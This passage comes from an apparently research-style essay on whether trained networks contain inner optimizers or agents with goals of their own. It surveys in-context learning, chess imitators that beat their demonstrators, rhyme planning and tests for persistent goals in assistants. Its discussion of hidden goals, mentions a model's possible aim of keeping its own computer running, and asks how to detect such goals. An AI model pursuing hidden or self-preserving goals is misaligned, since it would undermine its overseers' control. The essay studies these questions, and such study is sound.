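nostalgebraist argues that the network should not be called an optimizer even where the mathematics fits exactly. Any program can be described as optimizing something, since one can always invent a function that is highest when the program does what it does. The description becomes informative if the program could also optimize a different function. By this criterion, an optimizer must be retargetable, and the attention layer is not, because its formula happens to match the gradient of squared error and it cannot use any other loss.

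Suppose three examples have the same input, 1, and the targets 2, 2 and 8. The weight with the lowest squared error is the mean, 4, while the one with the lowest absolute error is the median, 2. A programmer can set standard training software to minimize either error. The attention layer will move toward 4 even if the prompt explains that the 8 was a typing error. New examples can change the rule it fits, but the layer still reduces squared error.

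The attention layer also fits poorly with Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search and an explicit objective. The layer doesn't compare candidates, and it doesn't store or calculate the squared error. It only takes the step that reduces that error. Von Oswald and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" mainly to emphasize that the network acquired its learning procedure through training, and they describe their networks as a toy model of the phenomenon.

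But retargetability comes in degrees. A network might contain separate circuits for three losses and use one or another depending on the prompt, or it might have a single parameter that an experimenter could change to switch it from squared to absolute error. There is no obvious point at which such a network becomes an optimizer. The three targets above would make a simple test for large models. An experimenter could give a model many prompts of this kind, some of which explain that large errors are copying mistakes, and measure whether its predictions move from the mean toward the median. A shift would show only that the model's behavior is flexible, so the experimenter would then have to check whether the same circuit produced both answers.

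The criterion is more useful for spotting empty uses of the word "optimizer" than for identifying danger. A maze agent that can seek only red objects may be impossible to redirect toward blue ones, but it would still pursue the wrong goal skillfully. The risk depends much more on what the objective is than on whether the agent can be redirected.

### An objective about the prompt

In these networks, the objective measures how well a temporary model fits numbers already in the prompt. Gradient descent on L(w) adjusts w and treats every xᵢ and yᵢ as fixed. The calculation never estimates how the network's output might affect later data, so it cannot favor an output because it would make the next number easier to predict. The fitted weights disappear when the sequence ends. This kind of optimizer is not a consequentialist, because it does not choose actions by their expected effects on the world.

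It is closer to the chess and grid-world predictors' estimate of the demonstrator. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that their networks' algorithm amounts to finding the most probable hidden rule, given the sequence so far and what was typical in training. The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts therefore agree in this case. The hidden matrix W corresponds to the player's skill or the walker's destination, and the network estimates it by gradient descent.

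The inner objective can still be the wrong one for a task. After training on continuous sequences, the networks received ordinary regression examples, written as alternating inputs and answers. They improved as they saw more examples, but less than they could have, because the first layer kept pairing every item with the one before it. Given 1, 2, 2, 4, the network learns from the intended pairs 1→2 and 2→4, but also from 2→2, which joins an answer to the next input. In longer prompts, these false pairs made the error rise briefly before it fell. So an objective learned in one setting can persist where it no longer fits, as Hubinger and colleagues feared, even when it has nothing to do with outcomes in the world.

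These results undermine the argument that an optimizer would be too complicated or inefficient for training to produce. For sequences with a hidden rule, training produced one because fitting the rule reduced the prediction loss. An inner agent would also need preferences about outcomes and a way to work out which outputs would bring them about, and fitting the context requires neither. Finding a least-squares circuit in a large language model would therefore be very weak evidence of an inner agent, because the circuit would be almost as likely in a goal-agnostic predictor as in one with a goal of its own.

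## Imitators that outperform their demonstrators

A network trained on the games of weak chess players sometimes plays better than any of them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, calls this a common point of confusion, because designers of imitation learning don't generally intend the imitator to find better solutions than its expert. This performance also suggests an argument for inner agents. Imitation can explain why a network plays as well as its demonstrators, but according to this argument, a network that plays better must prefer good moves to the moves people actually make. It must therefore be optimizing for something, presumably winning.

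But a network that outputs probabilities needs an added rule for choosing moves from them before it can play chess, and that rule can account for the improvement.

### Chess records with a rating cap

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games drawn from about a billion played between January and October 2023. The networks learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They received each game as a string of characters that ended with the result, with no ratings or rules. Each network then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

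The experimenters varied the sampling temperature T, which changes the network's probabilities p(m) into

q(m) = p(m)^(1/T) / Σ p(m′)^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favor the likelier options, and a temperature near 0 almost always selects the likeliest. At 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. The network capped at 1500 played at about the level of its cap.

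### How averaging improves play

Suppose the demonstrators find the best move in some position 40% of the time and make each of four errors 15% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the five moves these same probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power, which gives 0.0256 for the best move and about 0.0005 for each error, and then rescales them to sum to 1. The best move's probability becomes 0.0256/(0.0256 + 4 × 0.0005), or about 93%.

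If a game turned on five such positions, a player sampling at temperature 1 would get all five right about 1% of the time, and one sampling at 0.25 would do so about 68% of the time. Nothing in this calculation considers what happens after the move. It also fails when the demonstrators all make the same error:

| Temperature | Best move chosen, four different errors | Best move chosen, one shared error (60%) |
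|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 43% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote. In *Transcendence*, a shorter account of the work, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare it to a beginner who plays whatever move an auditorium of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. Each player blunders now and then, but most of them will avoid any particular blunder. Zhang and colleagues prove that low-temperature sampling also works on the records of a single expert who sometimes moves at random.

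They also prove that, under their assumptions, a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot outperform its best demonstrator. A perfect predictor sampled at that temperature in effect picks a demonstrator at random for each decision and copies that person. Its expected score is therefore the demonstrators' average, which can't exceed the best one's score. The proof assumes that every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the record for any given position.

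To see where the gains came from, the experimenters took 100 games that the network capped at 1000 had played at a temperature of 0.001. In each position, they also sampled 100 moves at temperature 1, then evaluated all the moves with Stockfish. The lower temperature raised the chance of choosing Stockfish's top move from 22.6% to 29.6%, and the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes scattered blunders.

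The network's final layer also grouped game records partly by who was winning. A predictor needs this information whether or not it contains an agent trying to win, because each record ends with the result and winning players choose different moves from losing players.

Zhang and colleagues think the network capped at 1500 failed to improve because its demonstrators' moves were less varied. In common positions, the variety of moves fell as the cap rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Alternatively, networks of this size, which have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, may be unable to play much better than 1500 whatever the cap. All three ended up near that level. Training a larger network on the same records would help decide between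 these explanations.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each of the nine versions of Maia, an earlier family of chess predictors, plays above the rating level it was trained on. They compare the lowest-level version to a committee of 1100-rated players. Zhang and Malach give that version, which was trained on players rated from 1100 to 1200, a rating of about 1500.

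Yet players share many of their errors. Maia Chess' *introducing maia* describes a recognizable "1100-rated style", which would not exist if weaker players merely mixed good moves with random ones. Even when a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. Anderson and colleagues describe a tempting but mistaken pawn move that Maia predicts people will keep playing until they reach a rating of about 1500. A predictor of 1100-rated players should therefore avoid many scattered blunders but still make this mistake, perhaps more reliably than the players do.

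### Combining what different demonstrators know

A predictor can also outperform its demonstrators because the demonstrators know different things. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 10% of cryptography questions correctly, a cryptographer does the reverse, and each wrote 90% of the records on their own subject. A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would answer 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions on either subject correctly, although each demonstrator averages only 50% across the two. Zhang and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here because the demonstrators don't contribute equally to every question.

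Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, separated this effect from averaging by training language models on paragraphs about fictional people and places, written by simulated experts whose beliefs were known. In the averaging experiment, each expert knew a random fraction of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most likely answer was right more than 80% of the time. When answers were sampled at temperature 1, accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

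In another experiment, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote more often about familiar subjects than unfamiliar ones. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy improved as the experts kept more closely to what they knew.

In the hardest experiment, a language model with a billion parameters had to answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know where an inventor was born and another might know who governs that town, but neither could say who governs the inventor's birthplace. The model answered 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names tend to occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert can answer.

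These models had also trained on as many as 80,000 two-step questions where one expert knew both parts, and their accuracy on the new questions rose steadily with the number of such examples. Learning to combine facts reduced the prediction loss, so a correct answer that none of the demonstrators knew is not evidence that the model wants to be right.

### Predicting a player better than any in the records

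If a predictor learns how play changes as ratings rise from 1000 to 1500, it might be able to continue the trend and predict the moves of a 2000-rated player it has never seen. Karvonen's skill vector didn't make the network play better than the players in its records, so this possibility remains open.

Maia-3, a newer model of human play, allows a more direct test. It combines a learned vector for weak play with another for strong play, weighting them by a rating on a scale that extends to 5000. A rating of 2500 weights the two equally, while 3500 gives 70% of the weight to the strong one. According to *Chessformer* (2026), which describes the architecture and its training, the human games used for training were balanced across rating bands from below 600 to above 2600. An experimenter could therefore enter a rating well above most of the data and see whether the moves continued to improve.

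In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied the rating setting only from 700 to 2500. Litman switched off each of the model's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much this changed the model's score for a given move. As the rating rose, the heads that mattered to the score tended to lie deeper in the network. For knight moves that attack the king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 of the network's eight layers.

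The rating evidently changes which parts of the network determine the predicted move, but a higher rating may not make the network search further ahead. The extra shift toward deeper layers for the winning move was about the same in checkmates that took one, two or three moves. Even blunders shifted deeper as the rating rose, although the model became less likely to play them.

Researchers have studied a similar form of extrapolation in models that learn from records labeled with the reward each one eventually earned. At test time, the user asks for a high reward and the model predicts what an agent who earned it would do. Zhang and colleagues mention this as another way to beat the best record. However, *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) relies on theory implying that the model can do no better than the best record if the user requests only rewards that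 the demonstrators could have earned. The model also fails to join the good first half of one record to the good second half of another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training does not constrain what the model does when the user asks for much more than any demonstrator earned.

The survey adds that requesting a high reward can favor gambles. Suppose a safe action always yields a reward of 50, and a risky one yields 100 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Every record with a reward of 100 contains the risky action, so a model asked for 100 will take that action and get 10 on average. An agent maximizing its average reward would take the safe action, but the model only predicts what people who got 100 did.

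Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, obtained the result that looks most like extrapolated skill. Their demonstrator knew where a hidden target was in a 9-by-9 grid but began by moving at random. Its recorded moves became steadily less random until it reached about 40% of the best possible score. A transformer learned to predict its actions from the earlier positions, actions and rewards. In grids with new targets, the transformer improved over repeated attempts and scored 14.08, against 6.36 for the demonstrator at its best.

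The transformer may have learned the trend toward better play and continued it. It could also have removed many of the demonstrator's remaining errors by favoring the most common action, because those errors were random. Zisman and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by also giving the demonstrator a consistent flaw, such as always taking a detour around one corner, and making the detour shrink over the record without disappearing. A predictor that favored the most common action would keep the detour, while one that continued the trend might eliminate it.

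### Telling the explanations apart

Search can find moves that no demonstrator played. An imitator might learn to search from its demonstrators and then search more deeply or consistently than they did. Outperforming the demonstrators doesn't show that an imitator has learned to search, even in difficult positions, because Ruoss and colleagues' network solved most of its chess puzzles without an explicit search. Searchformer did outperform the search it had imitated, but only after it was retrained on its own shorter searches.

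Several tests would help to separate search from the other explanations.

| Test | Averaging | Combination | Skill extrapolation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample at temperature 1 | Advantage disappears | Advantage can remain | Advantage can remain if the prompt calls for a stronger player | No advantage if the network still predicts its demonstrators accurately |
| Give all demonstrators the same error | Error becomes more common at low temperature | Error remains | Error may disappear if it became rarer with skill | Error may disappear if its consequences are visible |
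| Give all demonstrators the same knowledge | Random errors still disappear | Advantage disappears | Advantage can remain | Advantage can remain |
| Request a rating above the cap | No reason for improvement | No reason for improvement | Play improves | Play may improve if the rating controls the depth of search |
| Use positions whose best move the demonstrators almost never find | Fails | Succeeds only if the demonstrators know the parts of the solution | May succeed if the move becomes more common with skill | Succeeds if the solution is within reach of the search |

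Zhang and colleagues ran the temperature test on chess, and Abreu and colleagues ran it on fictional facts. Both results favored averaging. Abreu and colleagues also tested for combination by varying how far experts specialized. Their experiments varied the number of experts and how closely the experts kept to their subjects. They discuss misconceptions that non-experts share, but did not compare independent errors with increasingly similar ones.

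The shared-error test would be easy to run on existing chess networks. An experimenter could use Maia to find positions in which most players rated below 1000 choose the same bad move, then lower the temperature of the network capped at 1000. If averaging explains the network's strength, the lower temperature should make it play worse in these positions and better elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report an overall improvement but do not separate the two groups of positions.

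A test for search needs positions in which the other explanations fail. Suppose that only 1% of demonstrators find the best move and 30% make a particular error. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raises the odds of that error over the best move from 30:1 to 810,000:1, so averaging could hardly explain a correct answer. The experimenter would still have to rule out familiar patterns, then use patching to check whether the network relied on later moves. A brief literature search found no published study that did this with an imitator of rating-capped players, or that asked such an imitator for a rating above its cap.

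### Outperformance that would be evidence of optimization

The most surprising result would be a network that beat its demonstrators at temperature 1, provided that they all contributed equally to the records and the prompt didn't suggest a better player. A network could do this only by giving good moves more probability than the records warrant. In the worked example, giving the best move a probability of 0.6 and each error 0.1 would raise the network's expected loss from about 1.50 to 1.59, so it would play better but predict the records less accurately.

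A small network might show the same bias because it had failed to learn the rarer errors. The bias would be stronger evidence of optimization if it survived further training and if the same move became more likely when it won and less likely when it lost. If the network solved positions that no demonstrator could solve, and patching showed that it used the later moves, that would be evidence of search. But the search could still be part of an accurate prediction if the record suggested a player who would have found the solution.

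Neither result would show what the network was optimizing for. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), an agent imitated an expert while also seeking unfamiliar situations, and earned higher rewards than the expert. The paper attributes this partly to a match between the task's reward and the search for novelty. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the agent was pursuing the task's reward, even though it was trained to imitate the expert and seek novelty.

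A chess imitator that had learned to search could be searching for moves that serve the aim of whichever player it predicted. To test this, an experimenter could add an equal number of records from players who were trying to lose, with the same cap on skill, and label each player's aim. If the network became better than its demonstrators at both winning and losing, its search would be serving the labeled aim. If it kept tending toward winning moves when the labeled aim was to lose, even after further training on balanced records, the experimenter would have some reason to suspect that the network had a goal of its own.

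## Planning over words and planning over outcomes in language models

In a chess record every token is a move, so a network that chooses a token for the sake of later tokens is also choosing it for what will happen on the board. In ordinary writing, planning over words and planning over outcomes are separate. Someone who writes "an" because the next word will be "umbrella" is planning over words, since they are fitting the present word to later words in the text. If they write "it looks like rain" so that a friend will bring an umbrella, they are planning over outcomes, because they chose the words for what they will cause when somebody reads them.

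An inner agent with a goal in the world would have to plan over outcomes, but prediction training mainly encourages planning over words. A network that predicts "umbrella" is coming can give "an" a higher probability, which lowers its loss on "an". Predicting that the friend will stay dry helps only if the text later mentions it, or if it explains why the writer brought up the rain. People often write to get something done, though, so a network that predicts a swindler's letter may also need to represent what the swindler wants the reader to do.

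### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning over words comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small post-trained assistant that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, expecting it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

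To find out, they trained an auxiliary network to replace some of the model's layers, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original activations. They then traced which features contributed to "rabbit". Several were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the probability of those words at the end of the line.

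Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison disappeared along with the word "rabbit" because, as seen in the trace, the "rabbit" features had also promoted phrases such as "like a", which lead naturally to an animal.

The researchers also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The model had continued one poem about moonlight with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, injecting "green" anywhere in the prompt except the line break had no effect.

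"Green" doesn't rhyme with "light" or "grab it", but the model still wrote a sensible line leading up to it. The line break seems to work like the goal slot in Kobayashi and colleagues' grid-world network. The model writes toward whatever word is in the slot, even if that word breaks the rhyme. The slot can also hold more than one candidate, since both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. But the experiment doesn't show that the network worked out a line for each candidate and compared them, which an internal search would require.

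Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the auxiliary network may lack features for some words. They also describe their examples as cases where their tracing method worked, and estimate that it gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Rhymes in base models

Since Claude 3.5 Haiku was post-trained, the couplets can't show whether prediction training alone produces such plans. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including both the base and the post-trained version in every case but one. They steered each model as Karvonen had steered his chess network, using the difference between its average activations at the end of first lines with one rhyme and at the end of first lines with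 another.

Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering. It worked much less well only in the models that were worst at rhyming, which were small base models.

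Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme set it up. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Given "Soaring above bathed in a golden", a model may well answer "light" even though it has no first line to rhyme with. Every model, base and post-trained, supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, so planning over words evidently does not depend on post-training. Post-trained versions generally scored higher.

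Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reach a more skeptical conclusion about couplets. They require a planned word's representation to cause the model both to produce the word later and to write a context that leads to it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may help it produce "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't meet the second requirement.

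The researchers studied post-trained Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, steering changed the rhyme and often the words before it. But when the researchers removed the last word and kept the steering on, the model was about as likely to supply the new rhyme after its original line as after the steered one. The earlier words in the steered line apparently did little to make the new rhyme more likely. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues, who removed both the steering and the first line before having the model supply the last word. Active steering could favor the new rhyme strongly enough to hide a modest effect of the earlier words.

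Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning over a distance of one word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model usually did so. Its features for "accountant" activated features for "an", and switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Smaller models sometimes computed the later word without adjusting the earlier words to fit it. For example, they could compute that one dog remained and still write "there are 1 dog".

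Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan better, because the training text supplies "an" even after a model wrongly predicts "a". A model trained by reinforcement on its own text must continue from its mistakes, so this training may put more pressure on it to plan.

### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) test separately whether each position in the text contains information about the rhyme and whether the model uses it. They call a representation planning-compatible if a probe can predict the rhyming word from it substantially better than from other positions. They call a position a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme changes the rhyme the model writes.

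They trained their probes on 1,000 couplets. As a control, they also trained probes to predict later words in ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, the control probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The couplet probes did far better at predicting the rhyming word from the line break, about eight tokens earlier. The advantage of the line break over the next position grew with model size. It was clear in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, and in Gemma-3 models of every size.

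For the causal test, Ma and Rui took a first line ending in "fright" and copied in activations from the same line ending in "fear". When the patch succeeded, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the second line took the other couplet's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Rhyme readable at the line break | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
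|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Yes | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which activity at the line break affected the rhyme. Patching one layer at a time showed that the information determining the rhyme moved from the last word of the first line to the line break at about layer 30. Patching five attention heads recovered about 90% of the effect of the best single-layer patch, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts.

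In the other models, the rhyme continued to depend on the last word of the first line. A patch at that word is hard to interpret, because replacing "fright" with "fear" may change the model's representation of the input rather than a plan. The line break has no sound to rhyme with, so a patch that changes the rhyme from there is better evidence of a stored plan. Maar and colleagues' results suggest that models without a stored plan at the line break still choose words that lead to a rhyme, by using the first line again at each step.

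Ma and Rui don't specify whether they used base or post-trained models. Their Qwen3-32B was presumably post-trained, since Maar and colleagues couldn't find an open base version. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in both the base and post-trained versions of Gemma-3-27B, so the model's planning site doesn't seem to depend on post-training.

### Storing information for later words

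A network might contain information about the future without having prepared it for later use. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why such information is present. In pre-caching, the network computes something at one word because it will help predict later words, even if it doesn't help with the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the information most useful for the current prediction also happens to help with later ones.

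Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because later positions read the activations of earlier ones. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and θᵢ the parameters as the network uses them at position i. The gradient that reaches the computation at position i is

∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ,

where the sum runs over all later positions j. Wu and colleagues' myopic training deletes the sum, so that each computation improves only the prediction at its own position. If the resulting network is much worse, the ordinary one must have gained from pre-caching.

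The first experiment used a task that requires preparing for later steps. A small network receives a series of random numbers. At most steps the answer is the current number, but occasionally it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten. A two-layer network has difficulty calculating ten sines at once, so it does better to calculate each one when the number arrives. In one version, only 1% of steps required the sum, so about 90% of the sines would never be needed. The ordinary network still stored them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

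On ordinary text, by contrast, a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that used only the current token had a loss of 5.33. Myopic training therefore preserved about 94% of the benefit of using earlier text, which favors the breadcrumbs explanation. Among the Pythia models, which have up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in the larger models. All these networks were trained only to predict, with no post-training.

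The Pythia result is harder to interpret than the GPT-2 one, because Wu and colleagues started from fully trained models and continued training them with each method. Part of the larger models' loss under myopic training may come from having to unlearn what they learned in the original training. All the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which is too short to show whether a model prepares for a distant part of a document.

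Training rewards pre-caching because a stored sine or rhyme helps with later predictions but, as noted earlier, it doesn't reward choosing a next word that makes later ones easier to predict. Even strong evidence of pre-caching would therefore be weak evidence that the network tries to influence anything.

### How far ahead, and along how many paths

The distance over which a network prepares seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small networks from scratch, using prediction alone. They compressed each network's activations over a prompt into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for the activations behind each token it then generated. They compared the codes using mutual information,

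I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) ln [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

which is 0 if knowing one code gives no information about the other. If there are two equally common codes and they always match, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.

On sequences generated by an artificial grammar, the prompt's code was most informative about the next token. Ten tokens later, this measure of information had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value. When the network had to find a path to a goal on a graph, the information lasted much longer. In the shorter version of the graph task, the code was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the network was working backward from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-path network does.

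Each graph contained two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When the network wrote one correct path, its earlier activations still held information about the other. On short paths, they held 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On longer paths, which the network solved only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

The network may have considered both solutions and chosen one, but it would also represent both if it only marked every node leading to the goal. The two paths were equally correct, so choosing between them did not require valuing one above the other. Mutual information is also correlational, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use it only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning.

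### Changing the effect without changing the words

None of these experiments varied the effects a text would have. The results would have been the same if nobody was ever going to read the couplets, so we can't use them to distinguish a network that plans only its words from one that also plans their effects.

A modified couplet experiment could distinguish planning over words from planning over outcomes. Suppose a machine reads the last word of the couplet and lights a lamp. Under one rule, "rabbit" turns the lamp red and "habit" turns it blue. The other rule reverses the colors. The prompt states the rule so that the network has information about the effects, then gives the line about the carrot. The possible couplets are the same under both rules, and only their effects differ.

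Counting only couplets that end in one of the two words, the experimenter would calculate

shift = P("rabbit" | "rabbit" makes red) − P("rabbit" | "habit" makes red).

If the model writes "rabbit" 80% of the time under both rules, the shift is zero and the preference is for the word rather than the outcome. If it writes "rabbit" 85% of the time when "rabbit" produces red and 75% of the time when "habit" produces red, the shift is 10 percentage points toward red. With 1,000 couplets under each rule, the standard error of that shift would be about 1.8 points.

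A shift might still come from an association between words, so the second half of the experiment would keep the effect the same and change the wording. The trigger for turning the lamp red could be "night" in a poem, an odd number in an invoice, and a French noun in a letter. The rule could also describe red as light with a wavelength of about 700 nanometers. The shift should persist through all these changes if it comes from a preference for the outcome, but not if it comes from an attraction to a particular word or phrase.

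The experimenter would then have to find out whose preference it was, by changing the poet.

| What the network does | Poet wants red | Poet wants blue | Poet knows nothing of the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only words | No shift | No shift | No shift |
| Predicts poets who plan outcomes | Toward red | Toward blue | No shift |
| Has its own goal of making the lamp red | Toward red | Less toward blue than the poet's aim would explain | Toward red |

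The last column is the most informative. The experimenter could create this condition by putting the rule in a technical notice and following it with a poem by someone who died before electric light. The network would then have information that the poet lacked. The poet who wants red is a control that checks whether the network can apply the rule. If that poet's couplets don't shift, a null result for the ignorant poet would mean very little.

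A post-trained assistant might treat the rule as a hint that the user wants a red lamp, so researchers should also test the base model. Gemma-3-27B would be a good candidate because it comes in both base and post-trained versions and has a planning site at the line break. If the rule changed its rhymes, researchers could patch activations at the line break from one condition into the other to see whether the preference for a color had already affected the planned word.

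Red and blue also have the advantage of being equally uninteresting. A more realistic goal for a network, such as keeping its own computer running, appears in many stories about machines that refuse to be turned off. A base model could shift toward that outcome just by continuing such a story, as Claude did when it filled in a secret goal of making paperclips. The shift would be much more worrying if it also appeared in the invoice.

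### Valuing the candidates

An outcome planner would also have to evaluate its options. In a behavioral test, an experimenter could describe the result of each possible ending separately, have the model rate it, and then let the model choose an ending in a fresh conversation. Next, the experimenter would worsen only the favorite's result. A system that picks the best ending should switch to the one it had rated second. If the experimenter improved the result of the ending rated last, the model should begin to choose that ending.

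A model that predicts one consistent person in both conversations would also produce agreement between the ratings and the choices, so agreement would not establish that the network calculates values internally. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' graphs would allow a more direct test. An experimenter could add a toll to each correct path and train a network on the routes of travelers who take the cheaper one. Swapping the tolls would change the value of both paths without changing any nodes. If patching only the toll of the unused path made the network switch to it, the experimenter would have found candidates, evaluation and selection in one network, though that network would still be predicting the routes of travelers who prefer lower tolls.

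## Tests for goals that persist across prompts and characters

The lamp experiment tests whose preference a couplet reflects by changing the poet, and the same reasoning applies to any suspected goal. If the character changes, a goal that belongs to the character should disappear, while a goal that belongs to the network should remain.

This reasoning fails if the characters happen to agree. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, had seven post-trained models answer moral questionnaires as 200 random people, who varied in age, religion, occupation and country. Each answer was a choice among six levels of agreement. They measured how little the answers varied with the index

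I = 1 − H/log₂ 6,

where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. The index is 0 if the answers are spread evenly over the six options and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. It was 0.46 for questions about harm and 0.50 for fairness, but only 0.17 to 0.20 for loyalty, authority and purity. Lee and colleagues read this as evidence of strong internal preferences. But one of the statements was that hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst things a person could do, and people of every religion and occupation tend to agree with that. An accurate predictor of real people might score nearly as high.

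A better test would use an event whose outcome should not depend on what the characters want, such as a coin toss.

### A coin that decides the next task

In Marks and colleagues' experiment, a user tells an AI assistant that a coin flip will decide its task. If the coin lands heads, the assistant must calculate the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, the assistant must write a program that calculates how much of a toxic chemical to put in a city's water supply to do the most harm. The user flips the coin, and the text breaks off after "it came up".

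Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained assistant, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the dice problem was among the assistant's favorite tasks and the poisoning program was among its least favorite. Marks and colleagues then paired each of five preferred tasks with each of five dispreferred ones and used every pair twice, swapping heads and tails, for a total of 50 prompts. They rescaled the probabilities of heads and tails to sum to 1. Across these prompts, Claude gave a substantially higher probability to the side assigned to the preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50%.

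The coin flip is part of the user's turn, and post-training normally adjusts only the assistant's words, so nothing in that training directly rewarded Claude for predicting users differently. A fair coin lands heads half the time regardless of what the user or the assistant wants, so the correct prediction is known, which is rarely true in Porby's tests for biased predictions. A user could lie about the result, and coins in fiction often land whichever way suits the plot, but the base model treated the coin as fair when given the same text. The bias must therefore come from post-training.

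Other traits of the assistant spread less easily. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a data file. A network with its own goal of helping people would presumably have written the poem. Yet when Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a heading and the first step of instructions for making anthrax, also without chat formatting, it always changed the subject.

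### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

On the shoggoth view, one of those Marks and colleagues consider, these results arise because post-training has made the network's own preferences resemble those of the Assistant character, so the network biases the coin toward the harmless task whoever is speaking.

On the operating-system view, post-training has strengthened the Assistant's traits so much that they also show up in other text. Marks and colleagues call this persona leakage. Similarly, an actor's accent can show up in every role without serving any goal of the actor's.

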